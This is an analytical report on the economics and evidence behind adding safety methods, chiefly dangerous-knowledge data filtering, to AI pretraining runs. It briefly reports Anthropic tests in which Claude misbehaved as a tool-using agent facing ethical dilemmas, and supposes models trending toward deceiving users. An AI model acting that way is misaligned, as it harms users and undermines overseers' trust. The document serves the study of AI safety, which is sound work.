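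Expert choice also causes a problem when the model is in use. During training, an expert selects from the whole text, so what happens to one token can depend on later tokens, which don't exist yet when the model is writing an answer. Patel and colleagues believe that Meta switched to token choice partway through the run, and that the result was meaningfully worse than a model trained with token choice throughout. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms* also relays a rumour that expert choice explains why Llama 4 was disappointing, though its author does not understand why such a small mismatch would do so much harm.

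Meta also switched mid-run from public web data to pages from its own crawler, and struggled to clean and deduplicate the new text. It made some architectural choices without proper ablations, which are comparison runs that leave out one change at a time. Meta still recovered some of its investment by using Behemoth to train two smaller models, Maverick and Scout. If the analysts are right about all this, nobody outside Meta can tell how much each decision hurt the model, and Meta may not know either.

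Meta had a good reason to try these changes, because each promised to reduce a very large computing bill. Chunked attention made long texts practical to process, and expert choice kept expensive chips busy. Other developers have accepted risky changes for similar reasons. According to Patel and colleagues, most modern language models now use mixture-of-experts designs, and some use sliding-window attention, a smoother way of limiting how much earlier text each token can use. The Argonne team used SophiaG to train its 2-billion-parameter model on nearly 8 trillion tokens. The laboratory's scheduling rules favour jobs that occupy a large part of its supercomputer, so the team had to process a lot of text at each step, and SophiaG handled this better than AdamW, the established optimiser.

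### What a small risk costs

A rough calculation helps to show how much of a developer's caution comes from the danger to the run. Suppose that a flagship run costs $300 million and takes 100 days, and that a safety change adds a 2% chance of a fault that wastes a third of the run. The expected cost is

0.02 × 1/3 × $300 million = $2 million

These numbers are illustrative, because no developer publishes how often such changes go wrong. Two million dollars would pay for about 50 training runs like those of Tice and colleagues, but it is less than 1% of the flagship's budget. That amount seems too small to explain why a company would refuse a method it believed in.

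The other costs of adopting a method are probably larger. The table puts the $2 million beside three of them, using equally rough assumptions.

| Cost of adding a safety change | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of damage to the run | 2% chance of losing a third | $2 million |
| Compute penalty | The changed model needs 1% more compute to reach the same loss | $3 million |
| Delay | Chips stand idle for 3 days | $9 million |
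| De-risking run | Uses 5% of the flagship's compute | $15 million |

The figures for the delay and the de-risking run are probably too high, because a developer can give waiting chips other work and test several changes in one trial run. If we cut both by two-thirds, they still total $8 million, four times the expected damage. The table also leaves out engineers' time. Some new architectures are hard to divide among thousands of chips, and *Notes on pretraining parallelisms* calls the resulting slowdown in research "the greatest sin you can commit".

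The 2% figure may be much too low for a method that nobody has run at scale. At 15%, the expected damage would be $15 million, as much as the de-risking run, and a trial that reliably caught the fault would pay for itself. How much of the run a fault would waste also depends on the method. If a data filter removes too much, engineers can put the text back and continue from a checkpoint, but a faulty architecture may force them to start again. If the filter wasted 5% of the run and the architecture 60%, the expected costs at a 2% chance would be $0.3 million and $3.6 million.

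Developers still try to make training cheaper despite these costs. A change that reduced the compute needed by 10% would save $30 million on this run, while its risk, delay and trial run would cost $26 million on the table's figures. The developer would come out ahead the first time and could use the improvement again in later runs. A safety method can involve the same expenses plus a compute penalty, with no comparable saving to offset them. There is no agreed way to value a flagship behaving somewhat better after post-training because of its pretraining data, and no reliable way to predict that it will.

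I think this missing benefit matters more than the danger to the run. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by two months, partly to improve alignment, which suggests that a developer will accept a large cost when it expects something in return. At $3 million a day, leaving the chips idle for two months would cost about $180 million, although Anthropic has presumably found other uses for them. If a safety team proved that its method had a 1% chance of damaging such a run instead of 2%, the developer's expected loss would fall by only $1 million. Good evidence that the method improves the finished model would probably do much more to persuade the developer.

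## The evidence a developer needs before changing the recipe

Before a flagship run, pretraining teams test proposed changes in small models and estimate their effects at full size. Safety methods have to go through the same tests, although these mainly reward changes that make training cheaper. One of the fullest accounts of the procedure is the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an AI company that publishes its models' weights. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, about 23 billion of which are active for each token.

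### From a baseline to a decision

Developers start from a recipe that already works. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), the company's account of training its 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, notes that Meta built Llama 3 on Llama 2 and that the Chinese company Moonshot AI took the architecture of Kimi K2 from another Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.

The team then tunes this baseline, because almost any change looks good beside a badly tuned model. The best learning rate depends on the size of the model, so engineers can't simply copy it from a small run to a large one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), extensive tuning of a very large run isn't feasible either. Developers therefore tune small models and fit a formula that predicts good settings for larger ones. Reflection's formula is

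peak learning rate = K × N^(−α) × D^(−0.32) × B^0.5

where N is the number of active parameters, D is the number of training tokens and B is the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment. Reflection took the exponents for D and B from earlier research, and fitted K and α to tuning runs on its smaller models. Under this formula, quadrupling the batch size doubles the learning rate, and training on ten times as much text roughly halves it.

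Next, the team trains a pair of small models that differ only in the proposed change. For most of its architecture tests, Hugging Face trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took eight H100s a day and a half. That is about 290 chip-hours, or less than $600 at $2 per chip-hour. For Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, Moonshot ran some tests on a model with only 0.5 billion.

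A single pair of training runs can mislead, partly because two runs of the same recipe with different random starting parameters finish with slightly different losses. The result may also hold only at the model size tested. *Review Residuals* (2026) tests a new way of combining each layer's output with the signal from earlier layers. The change made a 60-million-parameter model worse but improved models with 590 million and 1 billion parameters.

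An optimiser's advantage can also change with scale. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) compared several optimisers on models from 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as the models grew. The advantage of ADANA, the paper's own optimiser, shrank or grew depending on one setting.

Developers deal with this by using a scaling ladder, a series of training runs at rising compute in which a change must keep its advantage at each size before it moves to the next. Reflection's ladder went from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, and the final model had 23 billion. Every model in a given test trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, so doubling the parameters also doubled the text and quadrupled the compute. If the ladder used the same ratio as the final run, a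 6-billion-parameter test would use about 7% as much compute as that run, and a 500-million-parameter test less than 0.05%. Reflection found little useful signal below 500 million parameters, so the poor result for *Review Residuals* at 60 million may not mean much.

Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, said in a talk that the ladder has changed how researchers work, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. Ten years ago, he said, they lacked the compute to test an idea at several model sizes, and now they can reach more confident conclusions.

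With results from several sizes, the team can fit a curve and extend it to the flagship. OpenAI used

L(C) = a × C^b + c

where C is training compute, b is negative, and c is a floor that extra compute cannot lower. It fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a held-out collection of OpenAI's own code. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run started and used no partial results from it. Reflection reports that Beam also reached the performance its ladder had predicted.

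Reflection periodically combined many proposals in one de-risking run at the next-largest size, which could reveal conflicts between them. If the result matched the forecast, the new model became the baseline for later tests. Reflection also used these runs to see how the latest recipe affected midtraining and post-training.

Reflection accepted a change if it reliably reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss across model sizes, and did not harm stability or scores on other tests. It applied this standard to data mixtures and number formats as well as to the model's design. Hugging Face has a looser rule and also accepts a change that brings another real benefit, such as lower memory use, as long as any drop in performance is acceptably small. Hugging Face rules out a change that hurts a small model, but if the change helps, the team wants more evidence before trusting it at full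 size.

### The compute penalty

Pretraining teams often convert a difference in loss into compute, which has a price. The compute penalty of a change is

P = (compute the changed model needs to reach loss L) ÷ (compute the baseline needs to reach loss L)

A penalty of 1.1 means the changed model needs 10% more compute. Reflection uses the inverse, so its figures are above 1 when a change helps.

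Teams can estimate P from the loss curve. Suppose that the baseline's loss falls as C^(−α), and that the change raises the loss by a fraction r at every level of compute. To get back to the original loss, the developer has to multiply compute by a factor P that cancels the increase:

(1 + r) × P^(−α) = 1, so P = (1 + r)^(1/α)

The exponent α is small. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early and influential study of these curves, estimated it at about 0.054. If α is, for illustration, 0.05, then 1/α is 20, and a 1% higher loss gives a penalty of 1.01²⁰, or about 1.22. If α is 0.054, the penalty is about 1.20.

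The table applies the illustrative exponent to the $300 million flagship run imagined earlier.

| Increase in loss | Compute penalty | Extra cost on a $300 million run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.01 | $3 million |
| 0.25% | 1.05 | $15 million |
| 1% | 1.22 | $66 million |
| 2% | 1.49 | $146 million |

Adding a floor to the curve, as OpenAI did, need not change the answer much. Suppose the loss is 2, the floor is 1, and the part above the floor falls with an exponent of 0.1. A 1% increase in the loss is 0.02, or 2% of the part above the floor, and 1.02¹⁰ is also about 1.22. The two curves give similar answers because they have the same slope at that point.

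A small regression therefore looks large to a team whose job is to find savings. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, Moonshot said its new architecture, training and data recipes together made Kimi K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. A single change with a penalty of 1.22 would have reduced that to about 2.05 times.

Instead of buying 22% more compute, though, a developer could accept the slightly worse model, and users might not notice. *ArchSpace* (2026), a study of how to record and compare architecture experiments, includes a set of pretraining runs with final losses all within 1% of the best. The run with the lowest loss did not score highest on the study's main set of benchmarks. A difference in loss may therefore matter little in practice, even when it can be converted into a precise amount of compute.

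Teams still rely on loss because, as OpenAI explains, it tends to be less noisy than other measures for comparing models of very different sizes. But Reflection treats any apparent change of less than 5% in compute efficiency as noise. At a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 5% change corresponds to a difference in loss of only about 0.24%. A safety method's true penalty of 1.03 could therefore go undetected, but ten such methods would together require 34% more compute.

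Forecasts are less precise than paired tests. *ArchSpace* extended its loss curves to runs with about 13 times as many tokens per parameter as the longest run on the ladder, and the predictions missed by about 1% on average. By the same arithmetic, 1% of loss is equivalent to about 22% of the compute. A developer that adds a safety method to a flagship therefore can't tell whether it reduced compute efficiency by 10% by comparing the final loss with the forecast, and needs a matched run without the method.

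### Why safety methods fit this procedure badly

The average loss may not reflect what a safety method changes, and it can be misleading even as a measure of capabilities. Hugging Face points out that a model trained on Wikipedia gets a lower loss than one trained on web pages because the next token is easier to predict, but the lower loss doesn't make it more capable.

Data filtering can appear to make training less efficient when it has only removed the knowledge it was meant to remove. Suppose that 1% of the test text covers a dangerous subject, and that filtering raises a model's loss on that text from 2.0 to 2.5 but leaves its loss on everything else at 2.0. The average loss rises by 0.25%, which gives a compute penalty of 1.05. A team that looked only at the average would record a 5% loss of efficiency. If it measured the dangerous subject separately, it would see that the whole increase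 came from that subject, as intended.

Filtering can also make a model repeat the remaining text more often, a drawback that may not show up in a small test. Beam's training run went through its science and technical text 2.11 times on average, because Reflection did not have enough of it to avoid repetition. If a filter removed a tenth of that text and the developer kept the total number of training tokens the same, the model would see the rest about 2.34 times. A small model trains on far fewer tokens and might never repeat any text, so it would not show the effect. Reflection avoids this problem by shrinking the dataset for smaller models in proportion to their training tokens. A safety team would have to do the same before claiming that its filter has almost no drawbacks.

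Tice and colleagues report that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems lowered average scores on seven capability benchmarks by at most 4 percentage points. That loss may be acceptable in exchange for better behaviour, but a pretraining team would want to know how much extra compute would recover it. Tice and colleagues trained models of only one size, so the team couldn't use their results to convert benchmark points into compute.

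If applied literally, Reflection's rule for accepting changes would reject a safety method that had no effect on efficiency, because it requires an improvement. Developers make exceptions, and Reflection itself filtered harmful content from Beam's pretraining data. Hugging Face's looser definition leaves more room for safety, but someone still has to measure the benefit and decide how much performance loss is acceptable.

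The benefit is hard to measure in small models, because they often lack the dangerous ability in question. If a 500-million-parameter model can't help anyone make a pathogen, filtering its training data won't produce a measurable drop in that ability. OpenAI had a similar problem when it forecast how well GPT-4 would write short computer programs. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and most of the forecasts were very accurate. But it could include only problems that every one of those models had solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because, it said, very low success rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. Success rates on the most dangerous tasks would probably be that low for any model on the lower part of a ladder.

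Trends in behaviour can also reverse as models grow. OpenAI reports that earlier models did worse on a task called Hindsight Neglect as they got larger, but GPT-4 did better. A developer extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted the opposite. The same could happen with a tendency to deceive users, even if it followed a consistent trend across three small models.

Another difficulty is choosing a test that gives consistent results across model sizes. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) fits loss curves to 53 model configurations of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters. The usual multiple-choice format of a general knowledge test gave inconsistent results across those sizes. Giving the models only the question and measuring the probability of each answer's text produced smoother trends. Tice and colleagues used two-option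 questions, so extending their experiment to much smaller models might require a different test.

Even a clear effect in the base model may not survive post-training. Tice and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, rather than a long reinforcement learning run. For Beam, reinforcement learning used roughly 7 million chip-hours (about 10,500 chips for four weeks), while the main pretraining run used at most 4.1 million on the same kind of chip.

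Reinforcement learning on that scale might erase a tendency from pretraining, or it might leave it intact because most of the tasks involve code and mathematics. A developer could find out by running the whole process twice, with and without the safety method. For a model like Beam, this would cost more than a second pretraining run. A shorter version on a mid-sized model would be much cheaper, but the result might not hold at full length.

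### Who can afford the tests

The table compares the compute behind several of these projects. The figures are only a rough guide because the chips differ, and Beam's GB300s are newer and faster than the H100s in the first and last rows.

| Work | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run by Tice and colleagues | 20,000 |
| Tests, a restart and debugging for SmolLM3 | 161,000 |
| The whole project by Ferbach and colleagues | 193,000 |
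| SmolLM3's main pretraining run | 276,000 |
| Beam's main pretraining run | up to 4.1 million |
| All training for Grok 4, by Epoch AI's estimate | 246 million |

Hugging Face ran more than 100 tests for SmolLM3, a model of only 3 billion parameters. Together with a restart and some debugging, the tests used 58% as much compute as the main run. The testing used as much compute as eight of Tice and colleagues' runs.

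Kyle O'Brien of Geodesic Research, one of Tice's co-authors, said in early 2026 that his group and the research lab EleutherAI wanted to study how the effects of data filtering change with scale but lacked the compute. He hoped they could do it in 2026, though perhaps not until the second half. No independent group appears to have studied filtering in models much larger than 7 billion parameters since then.

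Small scaling ladders are affordable. Ferbach and colleagues, mostly at universities in Montreal, compared optimisers using the equivalent of about 22 years on one H100. A ladder to test filtering could take less compute. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the parameter count. Adding models of 0.7 billion and 2.2 billion parameters to a 6.9-billion-parameter run of 20,000 GPU-hours would then take about 2,200 more. Training all three with and without the filter would take about 44,000 GPU-hours, or $90,000 at $2 an hour.

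Training models larger than 6.9 billion parameters takes much more compute. A model of 22 billion parameters would take about 200,000 hours, and one of 69 billion about 2 million. Training all three sizes with and without the filter would take 4.4 million hours and cost about $9 million. That is 220 times the compute of a single run by Tice and colleagues, but less than 2% of what Epoch AI estimates xAI used for Grok 4. The cheaper set of small models could show how the compute penalty changes with size at that scale, but not whether filtering still limits dangerous abilities in models large enough to have them.

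A developer could therefore gather the missing evidence for a small part of a flagship model's budget, while an independent group would need a large grant or donated compute. Developers may have run such studies privately. If so, publishing the loss curves would help outsiders judge how much of the remaining resistance is due to cost.

### What would let a developer decide

A safety team would have a strong case if it could bring the pretraining team the following evidence:

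- Results at three or more model sizes, each with a properly tuned baseline. The smallest should have at least 500 million active parameters, judging by Reflection's experience, and the largest should be able to do some of the dangerous things the method is meant to prevent. Three is a minimum, because a loss curve with a floor has three unknown constants. Three results are enough to fit the curve, and a fourth is needed to test it.
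- The compute penalty with error bars, measured separately on the subjects the method targets and on everything else. Repeated runs with different random starting parameters would show how much of the difference is chance. *Puro-2B* (2026), an account of a low-budget training project, adds a useful check. Its authors estimated that a new optimiser was worth 1.19 times the compute, then refitted the curve with each of their five model sizes left out in turn. The resulting range shows whether the estimate depends on one odd result, though not whether the curve has the right shape.
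- A benefit that persists through the developer's own post-training, including reinforcement learning at something close to production length. The comparison model should go through identical post-training, since the developer needs to know what the method adds to the safety training it already does.
- A way to undo the change without repeating the run. If a filter removed 100 billion tokens from a run of 10 trillion, the developer could train the finished base model on the missing text for about 1% of the original compute. Without such a cheap remedy, an unusual architecture would need stronger evidence on the other points.

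## Who decides what goes into pretraining

A safety team with all this evidence would usually have to take it to another team, because people who work on safety mostly don't run pretraining. In May 2024 Nick Joseph, a co-founder of Anthropic who was then its head of training, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he was in charge only of pretraining. After the more than 40 people he managed had pretrained a model, they passed it to Anthropic's fine-tuning teams, who trained it to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant.

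Joseph said pretraining had historically taken a large share of the compute, perhaps 99% in many cases, but Beam's reinforcement learning used more compute than its pretraining. If closed developers now divide their compute similarly, post-training teams have far more of it than they used to, and probably less reason to ask for a different base model.

### How developers divide the work

Anthropic's job adverts outline its teams but don't show who has the final say. The Pretraining team develops the next generation of language models, working on model architecture, algorithms, data processing and optimisers (*Research Engineer, Pre-training*). ML Performance and Scaling trains the production base models and keeps the large runs reliable (*Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)*). The Post-Training team then turns base models into the Claude models that customers use (*Research Engineer,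 Production Model Post-Training*). Another team works on moral reasoning, honesty and good character (*Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning*).

Suppose the Alignment Finetuning team wanted preference tags in the next Claude. The Pretraining team would have to tag the text, and the Scaling team would have to keep the run stable with the tags in it. Both would do extra work to improve another team's results. This is an inference from the adverts, and the teams may cooperate more closely than their titles suggest.

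OpenAI has several safety teams in a department called Safety Systems. One, described in OpenAI's *Technical Lead, Safety Research*, works on making models behave safely in a precise and robust way. Another creates training methods, environments and data that teach AI agents to make better decisions when a lot is at stake. According to OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, this team also turns real-world failures into training signals. Because the team learns from finished models, most of its improvements presumably go into the post-training of a later release.

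### Metrics, deadlines and code

Joseph discussed his team again in a 2025 interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator. According to a machine-written summary, Summify's *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws*, the team's core objective is to reduce the loss, and Joseph wants an evaluation to measure something people care about, have little noise and run quickly. Loss has little noise and is quick to measure. An improvement in honesty that appears only after post-training matters more to users, but it is slow to measure and probably noisy.

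When teams are measured separately, a company can make a poor decision even if everyone does their job well. Suppose a safety method has a compute penalty of 1.02, which adds $6 million to a $300 million flagship run, but saves the post-training teams $10 million of work. The company would be $4 million better off, but the pretraining team would see only a recipe that had become 2% less efficient, because the saving would appear in another team's budget. Someone senior to both teams would have to weigh the cost against the saving. They would also have to trust the $10 million, which is a forecast, as much as the $6 million, which the pretraining team can estimate from its own tests.

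The teams also have different deadlines. A pretraining team works towards the start of the next run, while a safety team mostly works towards the next release. Joseph told Wiblin that Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, as it stood in 2024, put safety teams under the same pressure as product teams. The policy required safeguards to match a model's dangerous abilities, so a missing safeguard could delay a release and its revenue. He liked that the policy was based on whether the company had succeeded, not on how much it had spent.

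That seems a sensible test, but it leaves the choice of safeguard open. A team holding up a product will naturally choose a safeguard it can finish in weeks. The policy could also have helped pretraining methods, since Joseph said its evaluations should give a positive result before Anthropic trains a really dangerous model. That warning might come early enough to change the data for the next run.

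To test an idea, Joseph's researchers first have to build it into the code base, then run a series of experiments that use increasing amounts of compute. He said this might take a day for a simple idea and months for a complicated one, and that researchers can't do all of it in parallel because each result affects the design of the next experiment. In its early days Anthropic wrote its own software for training across many chips, according to Y Combinator's *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws* (2025), another automated summary of the interview. One of its transcribed quotes is about how few people understand the whole system, from how the model learns down to how bytes move between machines. Most safety researchers probably don't, so they need help from pretraining engineers who have their own experiments to finish.

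Safety experiments also need chips. Joseph named people and time as Anthropic's main bottlenecks in 2024, but in the 2025 interview complained that outsiders don't realise how "chip-limited" AI research is. When chips are scarce, a safety experiment displaces some other experiment. One run like those of Tice and colleagues uses as much compute as about 70 of the small architecture tests that Hugging Face ran for SmolLM3, and a pretraining lead could reasonably expect more from the 70 tests.

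This isn't due to indifference, since Joseph came to the field partly because he worried about AI safety, and he left OpenAI with the group that founded Anthropic. His team is also open to requests from colleagues. According to Summify, it designs models with Anthropic's inference teams, who run the finished models for customers and want them to be cheap to serve. So people who work downstream of pretraining can influence the architecture. The inference teams probably find this easier than a safety team would, because they can state what they want in dollars or chips, which the pretraining team can weigh directly against the loss.

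### What Joseph said about alignment

Joseph also discussed whether alignment work, the effort to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, belongs in pretraining. According to Summify's summary, much of it happens in post-training, where researchers can try things quickly, but building it into pretraining could make it more robust. Software wrote that summary, so its wording is a poor guide to how strongly he feels about this. Supporters of pretraining methods describe much the same trade-off, but Joseph is the person who would have to approve those methods.

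His general approach to research is less encouraging. Y Combinator quotes him as crediting progress to "scale and careful science of the basics" more than to anything totally novel, though he was talking about capabilities. Next-token prediction won out over rival objectives because it worked better in practice, and a new objective proposed for safety reasons would presumably have to meet the same standard. A better data mixture fits his description of careful science more easily than a new objective does.

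In one example of the trade-off from Anthropic's research, Claude sometimes misbehaved in tests that put it in an ethical dilemma while it worked as an agent with tools. The researchers suspected either that post-training was accidentally rewarding this behaviour, or that the behaviour came from the pretrained model and post-training had failed to discourage it. Anthropic now thinks the second explanation is largely right.

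So the fault lay mostly in the base model, but the researchers found ways to reduce it without training a new one. Anthropic reports that training on machine-written documents in the style of pretraining text improved Claude's behaviour, and that the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning. Training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advises users about ethical dilemmas reduced the rate of misbehaviour in the tests to zero. When a later fix works that well, it is hard to argue for changing the next pretraining run, even if the problem started in pretraining. Anyone making that argument would have to point to behaviour that the tests miss.

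### Safety researchers who do pretrain models

In 2025, Anthropic's alignment researchers published a study in which they filtered dangerous text out of pretraining data and trained models from scratch on the rest. They evidently had the data, code and chips for an experiment, but that doesn't mean they could change how a flagship model is pretrained. More people will want a say in that decision, because a mistake in Claude's pretraining would affect the company's main product, while a failed experiment wastes some compute.

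OpenAI has gone further and set up a team for this work. Safety Systems includes a Pretraining Safety team, which OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* describes in some detail. OpenAI posted the job on 31 October 2025. The team has three aims:

- "Upstream" safety evaluations, which monitor how and when unsafe behaviours and goals appear during training.
- Safer priors, meaning better tendencies in the base model, so that later alignment training works better and costs less.
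- Safe-by-design architectures that give developers more control over what a model can do.

The new researcher would also design ways to select training data and introduce safety-oriented loss functions, so the job covers data, objective and architecture. OpenAI wants the team to reduce risk without waiting for full-scale runs. The team's work includes midtraining, so it could try some of its ideas on an existing base model.

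The advert describes what OpenAI wanted the team to do, which may differ from what the team has done since. By August 2026 OpenAI had closed the advert to applicants, which could mean it had either filled the job or dropped it. That month TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided the work of its Preparedness team among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain. The statement didn't mention pretraining, so it's unclear from this whether the Pretraining Safety team still exists in the same form.

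The biggest change at Anthropic in 2026 may be the transfer of more than 100 technical staff to projects that include alignment. Some of them come from pretraining and know the training code, which could matter more than the number of people. It is unclear whether Google DeepMind and Meta have a team like OpenAI's, and companies rarely publish such details.

### What a joint team can change

A joint team would know when the plans for the next run freeze. In the earlier example, with a run every 12 months, it could aim to finish just before that date and wait about 9 months instead of the average 15. It could also test its method on the real recipe, against a baseline that its colleagues had already tuned. Those colleagues would find it much harder to dismiss the resulting compute penalty.

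A joint team still has to wait out those 9 months like everybody else, and it competes for the same chips.

According to OpenAI's advert, the Pretraining Safety team is part of Safety Systems, which works with the Training organisation but is separate from it. The team therefore probably still has to persuade Training to adopt its methods. Moving the team into Training would bring it closer to decisions about pretraining, but its new managers might then judge its work by the pretraining loss.

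A developer could avoid some of these arguments by giving safety a fixed allowance in each run. For example, it could accept a total compute penalty of up to 5% for safety changes, or $15 million on a $300 million run, and let the safety team decide how to use it. The two teams would then not have to argue over whether each method was worth any cost. A smaller allowance might be hard to enforce, because Reflection treats differences in compute efficiency of less than 5% as noise. No developer is known to set such an allowance.

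### What outsiders cannot see

Researchers outside the companies don't decide what goes into pretraining and mostly can't see it. Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, worked on a study of filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data. Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, asked her about OpenAI and Anthropic. "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," she said. She thinks companies hide the details of pretraining because of competition and copyright risks. The copyright worry would apply to safety work in particular, since it is hard to explain what a filter removed without describing the data it was applied to.

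Secrecy about filtering makes outside evidence less useful to a developer. A published filter might remove 90% of the dangerous text from an unfiltered collection, while the developer's own filter already removes 70%, leaving 30%. If the new filter misses passages at random, adding it leaves 3%, a reduction of 27 percentage points. If it misses only passages that the old filter also missed, adding it leaves 10%, a reduction of 20 points. Either way, the gain is less than a third of the published figure, and the outside researchers can't tell which case applies or whether the developer has a filter at all.

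Safety methods that change pretraining have to fit the developer's own training setup. Preference tags have to work with the developer's tokenizer and text sources, and a new layer has to work with the developer's number format and optimiser. Researchers can get useful evidence by testing their methods on open recipes such as Olmo 3 and Beam, but a closed developer would still have to repeat the tests on its own recipe.

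Secrecy can't explain everything, though, because a developer's own staff know the recipe, can read the published papers and have the chips to adapt a method. The reason they don't use it may instead be weak evidence, the extra compute the method needs or the way teams are divided. They may also have tried it privately and found that it didn't work. If they don't publish that failure, outsiders could spend a year's grant on an idea that a company has already rejected.

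Biderman is also annoyed by the industry's claim, which she associates especially with OpenAI, that its datasets are too large for anyone to know what is in them. She wants to show repeatedly that this is wrong, and says publishing such work "enables more people to do better".

When OpenAI released an open-weight model in 2025, it said it had reused filters from GPT-4o to filter hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the pretraining data. This is a useful precedent for a safety team that has to persuade its colleagues. Once a filter is part of the data pipeline, developers can use it for the next model with little extra work, and the team may not have to make the whole case again.

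## Removing dangerous knowledge from pretraining data

Filtering is easier for a pretraining team to adopt than most other safety methods, because the team already cleans its training data and only has to add one more criterion for discarding documents. Deciding which text is dangerous is harder, as is testing whether a model trained without that text is less able to help someone do harm.

### How a filter works

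*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most detailed public filters, built to stop models from learning a set of biology topics that stand in for weapons-related knowledge. Kyle O'Brien, who led the pretraining work, later said he lacked the compute to study filtering at larger scales.

The filter started with a keyword search that needed only ordinary processors. A language model read 24,453 documents on the target topics and listed the technical terms in them, and a program then searched every pretraining document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training set.

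A word list can't separate a hospital's hygiene advice from a laboratory protocol, so a classifier can check the remaining 8%. The team fine-tuned a small text model on about 198,000 labelled documents to estimate the probability that a document covers the target topics. The filter discards documents that score above a chosen threshold. Engineers then replace the missing tokens with other text, or repeat some of the remaining text, and pretrain the model as usual.

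A filter can also work on single tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that a harmless document may contain a few sensitive sentences, and that a filter for whole documents has to keep or lose all of it. They tried two alternatives. In loss masking, the model reads the flagged tokens, but training ignores how well it predicted them:

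L = −Σ m_t × ln p(token t | all tokens before t) ÷ Σ m_t

where m_t is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. In removal, a placeholder also replaces each flagged token, so the model can't read it at all. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may still learn something about the subject from reading it. Removal prevents that and leaves holes in the text.

Wherever developers set the threshold, the filter will miss some dangerous text and remove some useful text. Suppose a training run uses 10 trillion tokens, of which 10 billion are dangerous. The rates in this table are made up to illustrate the problem.

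| Filter | Dangerous text caught | Harmless text wrongly flagged | Dangerous tokens left in | Harmless tokens lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 1% | 0.5 billion | 100 billion |
| Lenient | 70% | 0.1% | 3 billion | 10 billion |

Dangerous text is so rare that even the lenient filter removes more harmless text than dangerous text. The strict filter catches 95% of the dangerous text (its recall), but only about 9% of the text it removes is dangerous (its precision).

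O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. For the main pretraining data, they removed every document the word list flagged, 8.42% of the total, without running the classifier. They did use the classifier on one model's midtraining data, where it cleared nearly half of the flagged documents. The word list had flagged 9.36% of documents, and the final filter removed 4.96%.

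Anthropic's researchers had trouble predicting which classifier would make the best filter. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, scoring each by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each document scored highest, at 0.96, but doing this for the whole training set would have cost too much. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

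Chen and colleagues then filtered the data with the small model and Claude together. The model they pretrained on that data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than the one trained on unfiltered data, and the small model alone was a better filter. They suspect that their test documents, which a language model had written, differed too much from real training text. A good classifier score is therefore weak evidence that a filter works, and a developer has to pretrain models to find out.

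### What filtered models fail to learn

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of the same size as Tice and colleagues' and on the same amount of text. They tested the models on the biology part of WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, compared with 25% for guessing, so the team kept 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the choices alone. They also put 1,076 questions into a harder format, in which the model never sees the choices together and the researchers measure the probability it assigns to each one.

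The filtered models scored at about chance in the harder format. On the 868 multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, though circuit breaking lowered scores further. Circuit breaking is a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. The filtered models scored no worse than the unfiltered model on four general benchmarks. But the team stopped training once the unfiltered model reached about 50% on the full biology test, so even that model had little knowledge of biology.

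Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents, one filtered and one unfiltered. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, and they describe this as a 33% relative reduction because they count only the part of the score above guessing:

reduction = 1 − (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

The arithmetic is right, but the filtered model got only about three more questions wrong in every hundred, a smaller change than the percentage might suggest. Each accuracy figure has a margin of ±0.4 points, and if those are standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 44%. The larger limitation is that the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so there was little knowledge to remove.

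Rathi and Radford avoided this by choosing a subject that small models can learn. They removed medical knowledge and tried to keep biology in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the compute slowdown, which is like a compute penalty for the removed subject alone. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000 times when they removed tokens and about 30 times when they removed documents.

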